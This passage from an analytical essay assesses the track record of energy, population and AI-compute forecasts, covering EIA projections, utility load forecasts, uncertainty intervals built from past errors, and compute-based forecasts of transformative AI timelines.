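At lead times of ten years or more, EIA's projections of GDP were more than 15 percent too high on average, and its projections of energy intensity (energy use per dollar of GDP) were more than 15 percent too low. Errors in opposite directions can largely offset each other in the projection of total energy use. For example, if projected GDP is 16 percent too high and projected energy intensity is 17 percent too low, projected energy use is 1.16 × 0.83 = 0.96 times the actual figure, or only 4 percent too low.

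For lead times under about seven years, EIA instead projected GDP too low and energy intensity too high, because of base error. Its starting figures for GDP were consistently below the later estimates, while its starting figures for energy use were nearly right, so its starting energy intensity (energy use divided by GDP) was too high. At longer lead times, errors in the projected trends outweighed the base error, making projected GDP too high and energy intensity too low.

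O'Neill and Desai could not tell why EIA expected energy intensity to fall so fast. The agency may have overestimated future energy prices or improvements in efficiency, or underestimated how much more energy people use as they get richer. The overestimates of GDP probably came from the commercial firm that supplied EIA's economic forecasts.

Base error in energy use itself was under 1 percent, so it mattered much less than in population projections. In projections up to about seven years ahead, roughly half of the typical 2 percent error came from yearly fluctuations, such as those caused by weather, that EIA's model is not designed to predict, and the other half came from error in the projected trend. At longer lead times, the trend error was two to three times as large as the yearly variation.

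EIA could have made its projections of total energy use worse by improving only its GDP forecasts, because the error in energy intensity would then have had nothing to offset it. O'Neill and Desai quote Landsberg, who knew this problem from the 1963 study, as warning that you cannot "bank on offsetting errors."

### EIA's record since the 1990s

Soon afterwards, the errors stopped cancelling and began to compound, because EIA's projections of both GDP and energy intensity were too high. Total American energy use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s, and EIA's projections of it were too high as well. In its latest retrospective review, from March 2026, EIA gives two main groups of reasons. First, new efficiency standards and building codes reduced energy use below the level projected under the laws in the model. Second, after the 2008 financial crisis the economy grew more slowly than assumed,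 the COVID-19 pandemic reduced demand, and the economy continued to shift towards activities that need less energy.

The March 2026 review describes these trends without average errors for each quantity. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) does give averages, for projections published since 1994 and outcomes up to 2021. These are some of them:

| Quantity | Average absolute error (%) | Share of projections too high (%) |
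|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2 | 81 |
| Residential | 7.0 | 67 |
| Commercial | 7.2 | 57 |
| Industrial | 11.2 | 83 |
| Transportation | 11.6 | 79 |
| Energy intensity | 11.7 | 96 |
| Electricity sales | 7.4 | 71 |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9 | 63 |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8 | 8 |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8 | 98 |
| Wind generation | 29.4 | 16 |
| Crude oil production | 19.4 | 32 |
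| Crude oil price, after inflation | 45.6 | 33 |
| Gas price for power plants, after inflation | 46.9 | 58 |

The average error for total energy use is much larger than the 2 to 4 percent that O'Neill and Desai found. The two figures are not directly comparable, because EIA averages over all lead times, including some longer than theirs. But the direction of the error has clearly changed, from mostly too low in the earlier projections to too high in the later ones. Projections for industry are still too high on average, but those for transportation have gone from too low to too high and no longer offset the industry error.

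Ninety-six percent of the projections overestimated energy intensity, which seems to contradict O'Neill and Desai's result for long lead times. Short lead times explain some of the difference, because O'Neill and Desai also found that projected intensity was too high at short lead times. The period also matters, because the newer figures include the years after the financial crisis. A forecaster who had corrected EIA's projections around 2003 for the bias of the previous twenty years would have raised them and made them worse.

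EIA has projected energy use more accurately than energy prices, because energy use changes slowly while prices can change quickly. Cars, appliances and factory equipment are expensive and last for years, so most of the equipment that will use energy in the near future already exists. Slow population turnover helps demographers in a similar way.

Errors in projections of electricity generation also partly cancel out. Power plants' total output has to match demand, so a projection with too much coal usually has too little of something else. EIA's projections of electricity sales were off by 7.4 percent on average, while its projections of coal-fired generation were off by 48.8 percent and were nearly always too high. Gas, wind and solar supplied the electricity that EIA had expected from coal. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made it cheap to extract gas from shale, and cheap gas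 displaced coal. In some years, gas production was higher than even EIA's case with abundant oil and gas, which assumed faster development.

Some errors come from EIA's rule of assuming that current laws will not change. EIA (2005) gives the example of a 1978 law that restricted gas use in power plants and industrial boilers. Congress repealed it in 1987, and gas use rose sharply. EIA's outlooks from before or immediately after the repeal underestimated gas use in 2000 by considerably more than its 1990 outlook did.

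Errors in projecting GDP, oil prices and the weather do not fully explain EIA's errors in projecting energy demand. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, published by Resources for the Future, controls for all three in a 22-year projection record. EIA still tended to underestimate total demand by about 2 percent a year over the first five years, and the errors for some fuels and sectors reached 7 percent a year.

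### Twelve western utilities

Electric utilities need demand forecasts for their own areas because power plants take years to build. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared forecasts by twelve utilities in the western United States with actual demand up to 2014. The forecasts came from plans that the utilities filed between 2003 and 2007.

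Eleven of the twelve utilities overestimated growth in electricity use. They expected growth of 0.6 to 2.6 percent a year, averaging 1.6 percent, but actual growth averaged about zero. Public Service Company of New Mexico had the largest gap, with a forecast of 2.2 percent growth a year and an actual decline of 1.4 percent. Only NorthWestern Energy's forecast was too low.

Over all the years combined, the error ranged from 19 percent too high for Portland General Electric to 2 percent too low for NorthWestern. For the twelve utilities together, forecast consumption was about 7.5 percent above actual. Eight of the eleven utilities with forecasts of peak demand, the highest load they must be able to meet at any moment, also overestimated its growth.

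The recession that began in 2008 is the obvious explanation, and utilities can't fairly be blamed for not predicting it in 2005. But they kept overestimating demand after it had started. They lowered their forecasts in later plans, but not by enough, because most expected the economy to recover as quickly as it had after earlier recessions. Demographers call this slowness to take in new information "assumption drag". In a later version of the study, Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2018) name overestimated economic growth as a key reason for the errors.

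Utilities that sold more of their electricity to industry tended to have larger errors. A single factory can use a lot of power, and some utilities reported that industrial customers usually tell them about plans to arrive or expand but rarely about plans to close, so forecasts that rely on what these customers say will tend to be too high. Utilities with more complex models had somewhat smaller errors, but this is weak evidence because the sample had only twelve utilities.

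The utilities also built roughly the amount of generating capacity they had planned, even though demand grew much more slowly than forecast. About 2.5 gigawatts of old plants closed during the period, which explains some of the new construction. The utilities' plans generally did not set out how they would respond if demand differed from the forecast.

Forecasts have been more accurate in some places. According to Craig and colleagues, the California Energy Commission checked its forecasts of peak demand back to 1988 and found that they were usually within 5 percent of the actual peak, though again they were more often too high than too low.

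### Has accuracy improved?

There is little sign that energy demand projections have become more accurate since the early 1980s. O'Neill and Desai compared EIA projections with the same lead time and found no clear improvement in accuracy for energy use, GDP or energy intensity. In 1994 EIA adopted a new model with much more detail about individual technologies, but its projections did not become noticeably more accurate. Winebrake and Sakva found no improvement within any sector either. An earlier study did find large gains between 1978 and the early 1980s, as the effects of the oil crises faded.

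An elaborate energy model can add very little to its builders' starting assumptions. In the early 1980s, an international institute in Austria published a global energy study that had taken years and cost millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, almost exactly reproduced its results with a hand calculator and some of its main assumptions.

Very large errors in EIA's projections became more common after 2004. Sherwin, Henrion and Azevedo (2018) examined its projections of 17 quantities, grouped the errors by lead time, and called the top and bottom 2.5 percent in each group extreme. Extreme errors were more frequent in 2005–2014 than in the previous decade for 15 of the 17 quantities. For ten of them, including total energy use, every extreme overestimate fell in 2005–2014.

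Errors in different quantities tend to occur together because a single recession affects most of them. Even allowing for this, simulations show that if the energy system had not become harder to predict, the first result would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring, and the second less than 0.5 percent. Sherwin and colleagues add that the calm decades before 2005 may have been the exception, since year-to-year changes were as large in the 1950s and 1960s as after 2005.

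The projections' accuracy over twenty stable years therefore poorly predicted their accuracy over the next ten. O'Neill and Desai warned in 2003 that this accuracy might not last if another disruption came or if the errors stopped offsetting each other, and both happened within a few years.

### The internet and data centres

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* headlined "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used by the Internet* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the argument that followed. Huber and Mills calculated that creating, packaging, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. According to RMI's summary of the exchange, they estimated that the internet used 8 percent of American electricity in 1998 and expected its share to reach 50 percent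 by 2008. Their paper was for the Greening Earth Society, which received funding from an association of coal-burning utilities.

Jonathan Koomey, an energy analyst at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data where they could (Koomey, Kawamoto et al., 1999). The estimate for the internet fell by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 percent of American electricity. Mills had also told Congress that computing and communications as a whole used 13 percent. In an August 2000 rebuttal, summarised in Berkeley Lab's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, Koomey put the figure for all office, telecommunications and network equipment at about 3 percent, including the electricity needed to manufacture it.

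This was mainly a base error, far larger than any in the population projections. A rise from 8 to 50 percent in ten years is about a sixfold increase in the internet's share. Had Huber and Mills applied the same growth to a base of 1 percent, they would have forecast about 6 percent for 2008.

The forecast that computing would grow from 3 percent to half of all electricity use by 2008 was also wrong. Total consumption would have had to nearly double unless other uses shrank. Instead, American electricity use stayed relatively flat for more than a decade. People kept making claims like these long after the evidence had stopped supporting them. Many blamed computers and the internet for California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. Berkeley Lab's *Data center energy myth* calls this one of the biggest misconceptions about the crisis.

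Forecasters now expect electricity use to rise again, with data centres as a major cause. EIA's 2026 outlook projects that American consumption will grow by 0.9 to 1.6 percent a year until 2050, according to BIC Magazine's *EIA energy outlook 2026 signals new era*. Over 25 years, that is an increase of 25 to 49 percent. The 2025 outlook projected that generation would rise by about 50 percent, from 4,000 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 6,000 in 2050, according to Latitude Media's *EIA long awaited annual report released under difficult circumstances*.

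These projections depend on assumptions that may not last. The main case in the 2025 outlook held the rules of December 2024 fixed, but the new administration soon began to change them. The 2026 outlook also holds laws fixed. Even its case with exponential growth in AI servers depends on further assumptions about how much electricity each server needs and how heavily it is used. Errors in these factors could offset each other or compound, as errors in GDP and energy intensity have.

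Nobody can yet say whether the new projections are too high. The 1999 forecast was wrong partly because its starting figure was wrong, and EIA's outlooks start from much better data on total electricity use. Extending the flat trend would also be risky, because it assumes that large new customers will never matter. But utilities again have to judge how many of the customers who ask for power will use it. The Western Interstate Energy Board (WIEB, 2026) reports that very large new loads, mainly data centres, are complicating western utilities' forecasts. If data-centre developers announce projects more readily than they cancel them, utilities could repeat the overestimates they made with industrial customers in the 2000s.

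## Were the stated uncertainty ranges wide enough?

The ranges were mostly too narrow. In 1995 the UN issued low, medium and high projections for 212 countries, and in 2005 only about a fifth of those countries had a population between the low and the high. EIA's cases did worse, containing 14 percent of outcomes in a test on outlooks from 2003 to 2014. The UN's range for the whole world has done much better, but partly because two errors in it offset each other.

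### Why high and low variants are not prediction intervals

UN demographers produce the high variant by assuming higher fertility than in the medium variant and repeating the calculation. They don't say how likely the higher fertility is, so the variant has no stated probability, unlike a prediction interval. They also leave the starting population, death rates and migration unchanged, so the range excludes several sources of error that have mattered a great deal.

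Extra births take decades to change a population much, so the variants start out very close together. According to the National Research Council panel, the high projection of world population in the UN's 1998 revision was 1.3 percent above the medium after ten years, 7.1 percent after thirty and 16.8 percent after fifty. Single countries needed much wider ranges, even at ten years. To include 95 percent of the outcomes in 2005, the ranges would have had to run from 10 percent below the medium projection to 11 percent above it for countries with about a billion people, and from 31 percent below to 45 percent above for countries with about 100,000.

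The UN obtains its high projection for the world by adding up the high projections for all countries. This is right only if the errors are perfectly correlated, so that when one country exceeds its medium projection, every other country does too. For *n* regions of equal size and equal uncertainty, with the same correlation ρ between any two of them,

standard deviation of the total = standard deviation of one region × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

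where both standard deviations are in percent. Suppose ten such regions each have a standard deviation of 20 percent. With perfect correlation (ρ = 1), the total also has a standard deviation of 20 percent. With independent errors (ρ = 0), it has 6.3 percent. A correlation of only 0.1 raises that to 8.7 percent, more than a third higher. The right range for a total therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

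The same problem arises within a single country when a demographer builds the high variant from high birth rates and low death rates. This treats errors in births and deaths as if they always moved together. The range for the total population may then be too wide, while the range for some other figures shrinks to zero. Suppose the medium variant has 10 million old people in a population of 50 million, the high variant has 11 million in 55 million, and the low variant has 9 million in 45 million. Old people make up 20 percent of the population in all three, so a pension planner would see no uncertainty in that share.

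For energy, Kaack and colleagues tested the cases in EIA's outlooks from 2003 to 2014 on 18 quantities, at lead times of two to nine years. They left out 2009, when EIA updated only its Reference case. For each future year they took the highest and lowest figures from any case, the widest range the outlook offered. Only 14 percent of the actual values fell within that range. In a normal distribution, 68 percent of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

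EIA doesn't design its cases to have any particular coverage. Each case usually changes one or very few assumptions, while oil prices, economic growth and technology can all depart from the Reference case at once. The width of the range also depended somewhat on how many cases EIA published each year, which is a poor measure of how uncertain the future was. But EIA tells readers that it addresses uncertainty through these cases, and a reader who takes them as the limits of what is plausible will usually be wrong.

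Collecting forecasts from many people doesn't solve the problem either. Nearly all the 1970s forecasts of American energy use in 2000 shared one mistake, so their errors were correlated, and another dozen forecasts made the same way would have added little. Craig and colleagues conclude that forecasters of the period systematically underestimated uncertainty and also predicted too much energy use.

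### Building population intervals from past errors

If stated ranges are unreliable, a forecaster can instead measure how wrong similar forecasts have been and put a range of that size around the new one. Stoto (1983), in *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, did this for the US population up to 2000. Stoto measured the error in each projected growth rate, which is the projection's log error divided by its lead time, so that errors could be compared across populations of different sizes and projections of different lengths. The distribution of these errors was fairly stable in a sample of UN and US Census Bureau projections, so Stoto used it to set the ranges.

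Suppose errors in the yearly growth rate have had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Twenty years ahead, the log error then has a standard deviation of 20 × 0.003 = 0.06. An interval of about 95 percent extends two standard deviations, or 0.12, either side of the forecast in logs, which is from 11 percent below the forecast to 13 percent above it.

This assumes that a forecaster who gets the growth rate wrong makes the same error every year. The National Research Council panel used a more detailed model in 2000, with three kinds of error that accumulate at different speeds:

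| Kind of error | Variance grows with | Standard deviation at 40 years compared with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate yearly shocks, such as a famine | lead time | 2 times |
| Wrong growth rate at the start | square of lead time | 4 times |
| Growth rate that drifts away from the assumed path | cube of lead time | 8 times |

The panel estimated the importance of each kind of error from UN forecasts that started between 1970 and 1990, comparing projected and actual growth in five-year steps. It also scaled the errors separately for each country, since some countries had been much harder to forecast than others.

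To combine countries, the panel divided the world into ten regions and estimated how closely the errors within each region moved together. The correlation averaged only 0.15, ranging from 0.01 in the Middle East to 0.50 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where the collapse of communism affected many countries at once. Populations can move together without the errors doing so, for example when fertility falls across a whole region and forecasters expect it.

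For its main results, the panel chose a correlation of 0.375, well above the average, because it saw no reason to expect fewer political upheavals in future. It then ran 10,000 simulations. The table compares some of the resulting 95 percent intervals for 2050 with the UN's low and high variants at the same fifty-year lead time. All figures are percentages above or below the central projection.

| Region | UN low to high | 95% interval from past errors |
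|---|---|---|
| Western and Middle Africa | −13 to +16 | −26 to +55 |
| Middle East | −15 to +16 | −51 to +221 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | −17 to +19 | −20 to +29 |
| South Asia and China | −16 to +16 | −17 to +20 |
| Northern America and Australia | −15 to +15 | −11 to +12 |
| Western Europe | −10 to +12 | −9 to +10 |
| World | −15 to +17 | −8 to +14 |

The UN's variants span nearly the same percentage range in Western and Middle Africa as in Northern America, although the African projections have been far less accurate. The ranges are too narrow for most developing regions. The world range is slightly wider than the 95 percent interval, because adding up the high variants assumes that countries' errors are perfectly correlated. It is still reasonable because the overly narrow ranges for many countries offset the overly high correlation. Correcting only one of these errors would have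 made the world range worse.

The Middle East's upper limit of +221 percent surprised even the panel. The thirty years of data included the war in Kuwait and unpredictable migration to the oil states, and one war can dominate an estimate based on so short a record. The panel thought the model might need changing for this region.

The panel did not test its intervals on outcomes left out of the fitting, but a rough check is now possible for world population. Interpolating between the panel's intervals for 2010 and 2030 gives about 7.4 to 8.1 billion people for 2024. The UN now puts the 2024 population at 8.2 billion, which is above that range. The panel also published adjusted intervals. The first adjustments allowed for error in the starting population and for the fact that the UN's projections really started from 1995. They raise the upper limit for 2024 to about 8.2 billion, almost exactly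 the actual figure. The last adjustment assumed a correlation of 0.1 between regions instead of zero, which raises the limit to about 8.3 billion and puts the outcome inside the interval.

One outcome can't show whether a 95 percent interval is calibrated, but this one does show how much can depend on the correlation between regions. The panel calculated that a correlation of 0.1 increases the world's uncertainty by 25 to 30 percent, and a correlation of 0.2 increases it by about 50 percent. Yet the panel's data could not distinguish a correlation as low as 0.1 from zero.

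### Building energy intervals from past errors

Kaack and colleagues did hold back part of the record. They built intervals from EIA's errors between 1985 and 2002 and tested them on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014. They compared four methods:

- the past errors exactly as they were, including any bias
- the same errors, shifted so that EIA's Reference case is in the middle
- a normal distribution centred on the Reference case, with the standard deviation of the past errors
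- a normal distribution centred on the Reference case, with a standard deviation taken from how much the quantity itself had changed over periods of the same length

The last method needs no record of past forecasts, which makes it attractive in fields with a short one, such as AI.

To rank the methods, they used the continuous ranked probability score. If X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast distribution and *y* is the actual value,

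score = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

A lower score is better. The first term penalises a distribution that is far from the outcome. The second reduces the penalty for spread that reflects real uncertainty, but a needlessly wide distribution still scores worse than a narrow one near the outcome. For a forecast of a single number, the second term is zero and the score is the size of the error.

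The normal distribution based on past errors was the best method for nine of the 18 quantities and the best or second best for 14. It beat EIA's range of cases for all 18, by a statistically significant margin each time. Using the raw errors, including their bias, was best for only two quantities, coal production and household energy use. For the other 16, correcting the Reference case for its past bias made it less accurate. EIA's past errors were therefore useful for estimating the size of its next errors but not their direction.

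A method can score better than EIA's cases, which contained 14 percent of outcomes, and still not be well calibrated. Kaack and colleagues chose this score as their main test because direct checks of calibration didn't help much in comparing the methods. Their result shows that intervals based on past errors were clearly better than the cases, but not that a 95 percent interval contained 95 percent of outcomes.

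The past errors were large. Ten years ahead, their standard deviation was 13 percent for American petroleum consumption and 0.865 in logs, or a factor of about 2.4, for the oil price after inflation. If the Reference case had oil at $70 a barrel in ten years, a 68 percent interval would run from $29 to $166, and a 95 percent interval from about $13 to $380. Ranges this wide may be of little use to a company deciding whether to drill, but a narrower range would need some reason to think that EIA had become better at forecasting oil prices.

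Even these estimates rest on less evidence than the number of errors suggests, because errors in successive outlooks are correlated. EIA overestimated coal prices for many years and then underestimated them for many years. The errors therefore form two clusters, which a normal distribution fits poorly, and are closer to two independent observations than to thirty.

Kaack and colleagues recommended that EIA publish the standard deviations of its past errors, and EIA did so in its 2022 retrospective for lead times of up to 15 years. Readers can use these standard deviations to put an interval around any new projection of the same quantity.

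### How far outcomes fell outside the stated range

Past errors can also show how much a forecaster's own range needs widening. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, divided each error by the uncertainty that the forecaster had stated. For a projection with low, medium and high figures, the steps are:

1. Assume the forecaster meant the range from low to high to hold the outcome with 68 percent probability. Half the range is then one stated standard deviation.
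2. Subtract the medium projection from the outcome and divide by the stated standard deviation. A result of 3 means that the outcome was three stated standard deviations too high for the forecast.
3. Do this for every projection, ignore the signs, and plot the share of results larger than 1, 2, 3 and so on.

If forecasters stated their uncertainty correctly and errors followed a normal distribution, 5 percent of outcomes would fall more than about two standard deviations from the forecast, and 0.27 percent would fall more than three.

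Shlyakhter applied the method to the UN's 1973 projections of national populations for 1985, and to the EIA's projections for 1990 from its 1983, 1985 and 1987 outlooks. In both fields, large misses were far more common than a normal distribution allows, a pattern known as "fat tails". *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) adds in its abstract that triangular distributions, which some analysts prefer for their simplicity, do even worse because they give extreme outcomes zero probability.

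Shlyakhter's explanation is that forecasters understate their uncertainty by varying amounts. Suppose the true standard deviation is *t* times the stated one, where *t* is never less than 1 and differs from case to case. Each error then comes from a normal distribution, but a mixture of many normal distributions with different widths has fat tails. A single number, *u*, measures how widely *t* varies. If *u* is zero, every forecaster is right about the uncertainty and the mixture is just the normal distribution. For values of *u* of at least 1 and misses of at least three stated standard deviations, there is a convenient approximation:

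chance of a miss larger than *x* stated standard deviations ≈ e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

The best fit for both population and energy was a *u* of about 3.

Suppose an agency projects that a country will have 20 million people, with a low variant of 18 million and a high variant of 22 million. The stated standard deviation is 2 million. How likely is the projection to miss by more than 6 million?

| Assumption about errors | Chance of a miss of more than 6 million |
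|---|---|
| Normal distribution (*u* = 0) | 0.27%, or 1 in 370 |
| *u* = 1 | 10%, or 1 in 10 |
| *u* = 3 | 33%, or 1 in 3 |

A planner who trusted the stated range would consider such a miss practically impossible, but according to the historical record it happens about a third of the time. On the curve for *u* = 3, also, only about 30 percent of outcomes fall between the low and high figures, instead of the assumed 68 percent.

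The middle row is typical of physics. Shlyakhter compared old measurements of quantities such as particle masses with much more precise later ones. Between 15 and 30 percent of the later values were more than two standard errors from the old ones, instead of the expected 5 percent. For example, the electron mass accepted in 1961 was 3.3 standard errors from the value accepted in 1990. Physicists state their standard errors explicitly, so readers misunderstanding the range can't explain these errors.

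More information did not make the forecasters less overconfident. EIA's 1987 projections for 1990 had somewhat smaller errors than its 1983 projections, but also narrower ranges, so the plots of error relative to stated range were almost identical for the different years. Projections for broad sectors of the economy were no better in this respect than those for narrow ones. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) reports a similar pattern in measurements of a free neutron's lifetime, where errors shrank over the years but not relative to the stated uncertainty.

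Shlyakhter's figures for population and energy assume that the UN and EIA ranges had a 68 percent chance of holding the outcome, which neither organization ever said. Their overconfidence would be worse than the figures suggest if they meant a higher probability, and milder if they meant a lower one. Shlyakhter also removed the most extreme cases, so the full record is worse than the fitted curve. About a quarter of the energy projections missed by more than 100 stated standard deviations, which is possible only if the low and high cases were almost the same. The analysis also left out at least 31 of the 164 countries.

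Taken literally, the correction can give implausibly wide intervals. With *u* at 3, a 95 percent interval has to extend about 8.1 stated standard deviations on either side of the forecast, roughly four times the usual 1.96. In the example, it would run from 4 million to 36 million people. Demographers can narrow that range because populations turn over slowly. Shlyakhter acknowledges that a default factor ignores the merits of a particular study, and that the tails sometimes have to be cut off using outside knowledge. The factor is most useful to someone who has a forecaster's range and no other way to judge it.

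Shlyakhter's fat tail seems to conflict with Kaack and colleagues' finding that a normal distribution worked well for energy. But Kaack and colleagues took the distribution's width from EIA's actual errors, separately for each quantity and lead time, while Shlyakhter took it from the stated ranges and pooled many quantities, some with far worse ranges than others. Much of the fat tail comes from mixing those quantities. Some probably remains even for a single quantity, since errors in total energy use and in petroleum and coal consumption failed tests for normality. Kaack and colleagues also warn that a normal distribution may underestimate the chance of extreme events.

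### The UN's probabilistic projections

In the early 2010s, the statistician Adrian Raftery and colleagues developed a method for assigning probabilities to UN population projections. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range as data come in.

The method models each country's move from large families to small ones with a curve in which fertility falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it approaches a low level. Each country has its own curve, but the model assumes that the curves are similar, so data from other countries can help estimate the curve for a country with poor data. A similar curve describes gains in life expectancy. The method then simulates many future paths for fertility and life expectancy and runs the usual cohort-component calculation on each. The 80 percent interval for 2050 is a range that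 contains 80 percent of the resulting populations. Because births and deaths vary separately from path to path, the method no longer needs to assume that high fertility always comes with low mortality.

Researchers test such models by withholding data from recent decades. *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates* describes a test of this kind for regions within 47 countries. The researchers fitted the model to data for 1950–1995, projected 1995–2010 and compared the results with what had happened, then did the same for 1990–2010. They also checked the average fertility across each country's regions. This check matters because a model can give good intervals for every region and still give far too narrow an interval for the average if it doesn't account for the correlation between regions.

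*Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* reports that validation tests suggest the UN's national models are well calibrated. No one can claim as much for the old variants, but such tests are easier than real forecasting because the people who chose the shape of the curves already knew how fertility had changed in the decades withheld from the models. About 200 countries over the same twenty years are also not 200 independent trials, because a worldwide surprise affects them all. And good coverage over two decades is only weak evidence about intervals for 2100.

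The first version of the method also left out uncertainty about migration by using a single assumed path for each country, although researchers were already working on a probabilistic alternative. The omission hardly matters for the world total, but it is a serious gap for individual countries, where migration is one of the largest sources of error.

### Will future errors resemble past ones?

Every interval built from past errors assumes that future errors will be of similar size, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Craig and colleagues argue that nobody can properly validate long-range energy models, because validation requires the structure of the system to stay constant, and economies change as people invent things and respond to events. Energy became harder to predict after 2004, and EIA keeps changing its model, so its old errors come partly from a model that no longer exists.

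The test by Kaack and colleagues partly answers this objection, because it covers the same change. They applied errors from the calmer period to the more turbulent one, and the resulting intervals still clearly beat EIA's own cases. They accept that nobody can be sure this will hold in future, and recommend the method "in the absence of other insights". Their recommendation seems right to me only in a modest sense. The objection shows that intervals from past errors may be too narrow, but that is no reason to go back to ranges that were even narrower.

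Using a longer record also helps, because it can widen the range. The National Research Council panel's data began in 1970, and the following thirty years were unusually calm for some countries. The upper limit of its 95 percent interval for the American population fifty years ahead was 15 percent above the forecast. Lee and Tuljapurkar, in an earlier study using data from the whole 20th century, put that limit at 37 percent. For Finland, the limit was 40 percent using records going back to the 18th century, compared with 31 percent using the recent data.

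To correct for this, the panel combined each country's own record with the average for its region, which it gave a weight of 15 percent. This guards against judging a country predictable because its record covers a quiet period. It raised the American limit only to about 20 percent, far below the figure from the longer record. The panel also warned against widening every interval automatically, since some countries had been through unusually turbulent decades and their intervals might already be too wide.

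The panel let its readers decide, in part, how much uncertainty to assume. For a fifty-year projection of world population, it suggested a 95 percent range of about 15 percent either way for readers who thought forecasting had become easier, and 20 percent for those who thought it had become harder.

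## How have AI forecasts based on training compute fared?

The record is short and mixed. In 2018 the AI company OpenAI reported what became the best-known compute trend, that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Growth fell far below that pace almost immediately. The best-known forecast based on compute of when AI would transform the economy came from a 2020 report. Its author first gave a median date of 2050, then moved it to 2040 two years later.

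### From compute to a date

The forecaster starts by projecting training compute. Later models need less compute to reach the same level, so the next step is to adjust for algorithmic efficiency:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency is 1 in some base year, effective compute is the number of operations that the base year's methods would have needed for the same result. The forecaster then assumes that a capability appears once effective compute reaches a certain level. If both factors grow at steady rates,

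years to wait = ln(required level / current level) / (ln of compute growth factor + ln of efficiency growth factor)

Suppose a capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and reaches that level in ln(10,000)/ln(30), or about 2.7, years.

The required level is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can observe it until the capability arrives. Very fast growth makes this weakness harder to see in the forecast dates. At 30-fold growth a year, two forecasters who disagree about the required level by a factor of a million differ by only four years in their dates. If compute and efficiency each doubled every year, their dates would differ by ten years.

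### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covered well-known systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace for computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI named algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress, and measured compute because it is much easier to quantify than the other two.

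OpenAI made its projection conditional, saying that "as long as this trend continues", people should prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined what would happen if the compute used in experiments kept growing that fast. Sustaining the trend would soon have become extremely expensive. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. If the price of computation halved every two years, spending on the largest run would have to grow about eightfold a year, so a run that cost $10 million in 2018 would be followed by one costing about $360 billion in 2023.

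The trend broke long before money on that scale became an issue. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added newer systems to OpenAI's graph and found that the compute used in the largest runs had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Extending the trend over those three years would have overestimated compute by a factor of more than 500.

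Over longer periods, training compute has grown fast, but well below the rate implied by OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. In a larger data set, it doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. For the most advanced language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports a doubling time of 5.2 months since 2020, or fivefold growth a year. A forecaster who started from the right level for these models in 2020 and applied OpenAI's doubling time would have predicted about 66 times too much compute after five years, a timing error of 2.6 years.

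The fivefold growth is consistent with the near-standstill of 2018 to 2021 because the two series cover different systems. OpenAI's graph showed the largest training runs of any kind, including one for a Go player, while Epoch AI's trend follows language models. Language models could grow quickly for some time before they exceeded the old records. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of series, which a forecaster has to make before fitting any curve.

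### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) tried to estimate how much training compute would be needed for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, so a forecaster can study something measurable instead of guessing at a date directly. The anchors are comparisons with biology, ranging from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood to the computation evolution needed to produce brains.

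The model then estimates when someone could obtain that much compute. Cotra's best-guess version gave a probability of about 46 percent by 2050, and Cotra's overall median was 2050. In August 2022, only two years later, Cotra moved the median to 2040, which shortened the expected wait from 30 years to 18.

The result was always sensitive to its inputs. One reader recalled working through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each parameter to a more plausible value, and getting a median of around 2030, 20 years earlier than Cotra's.

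Other forecasters have moved the same way. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from compute-based models and prediction markets are now in the 2030s, while expert forecasts five years earlier pointed to mid-century. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more credible because different methods agree on it. This agreement deserves only modest weight, since people using all these methods saw the same new AI systems and read one another's forecasts, and the energy forecasters of the 1970s also agreed with one another but were wrong.

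It is too early to score a median forecast of 2040 or 2050. But when a forecaster moves the date by a decade after two years, the change is some evidence of how uncertain the first date was.

### Compute growth and its limits in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much computing performance each year as the year before. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2-fold a year, which fits Epoch's estimate reasonably well. Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending, the part most exposed to a change in investor sentiment.

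The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales only if runs last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips.

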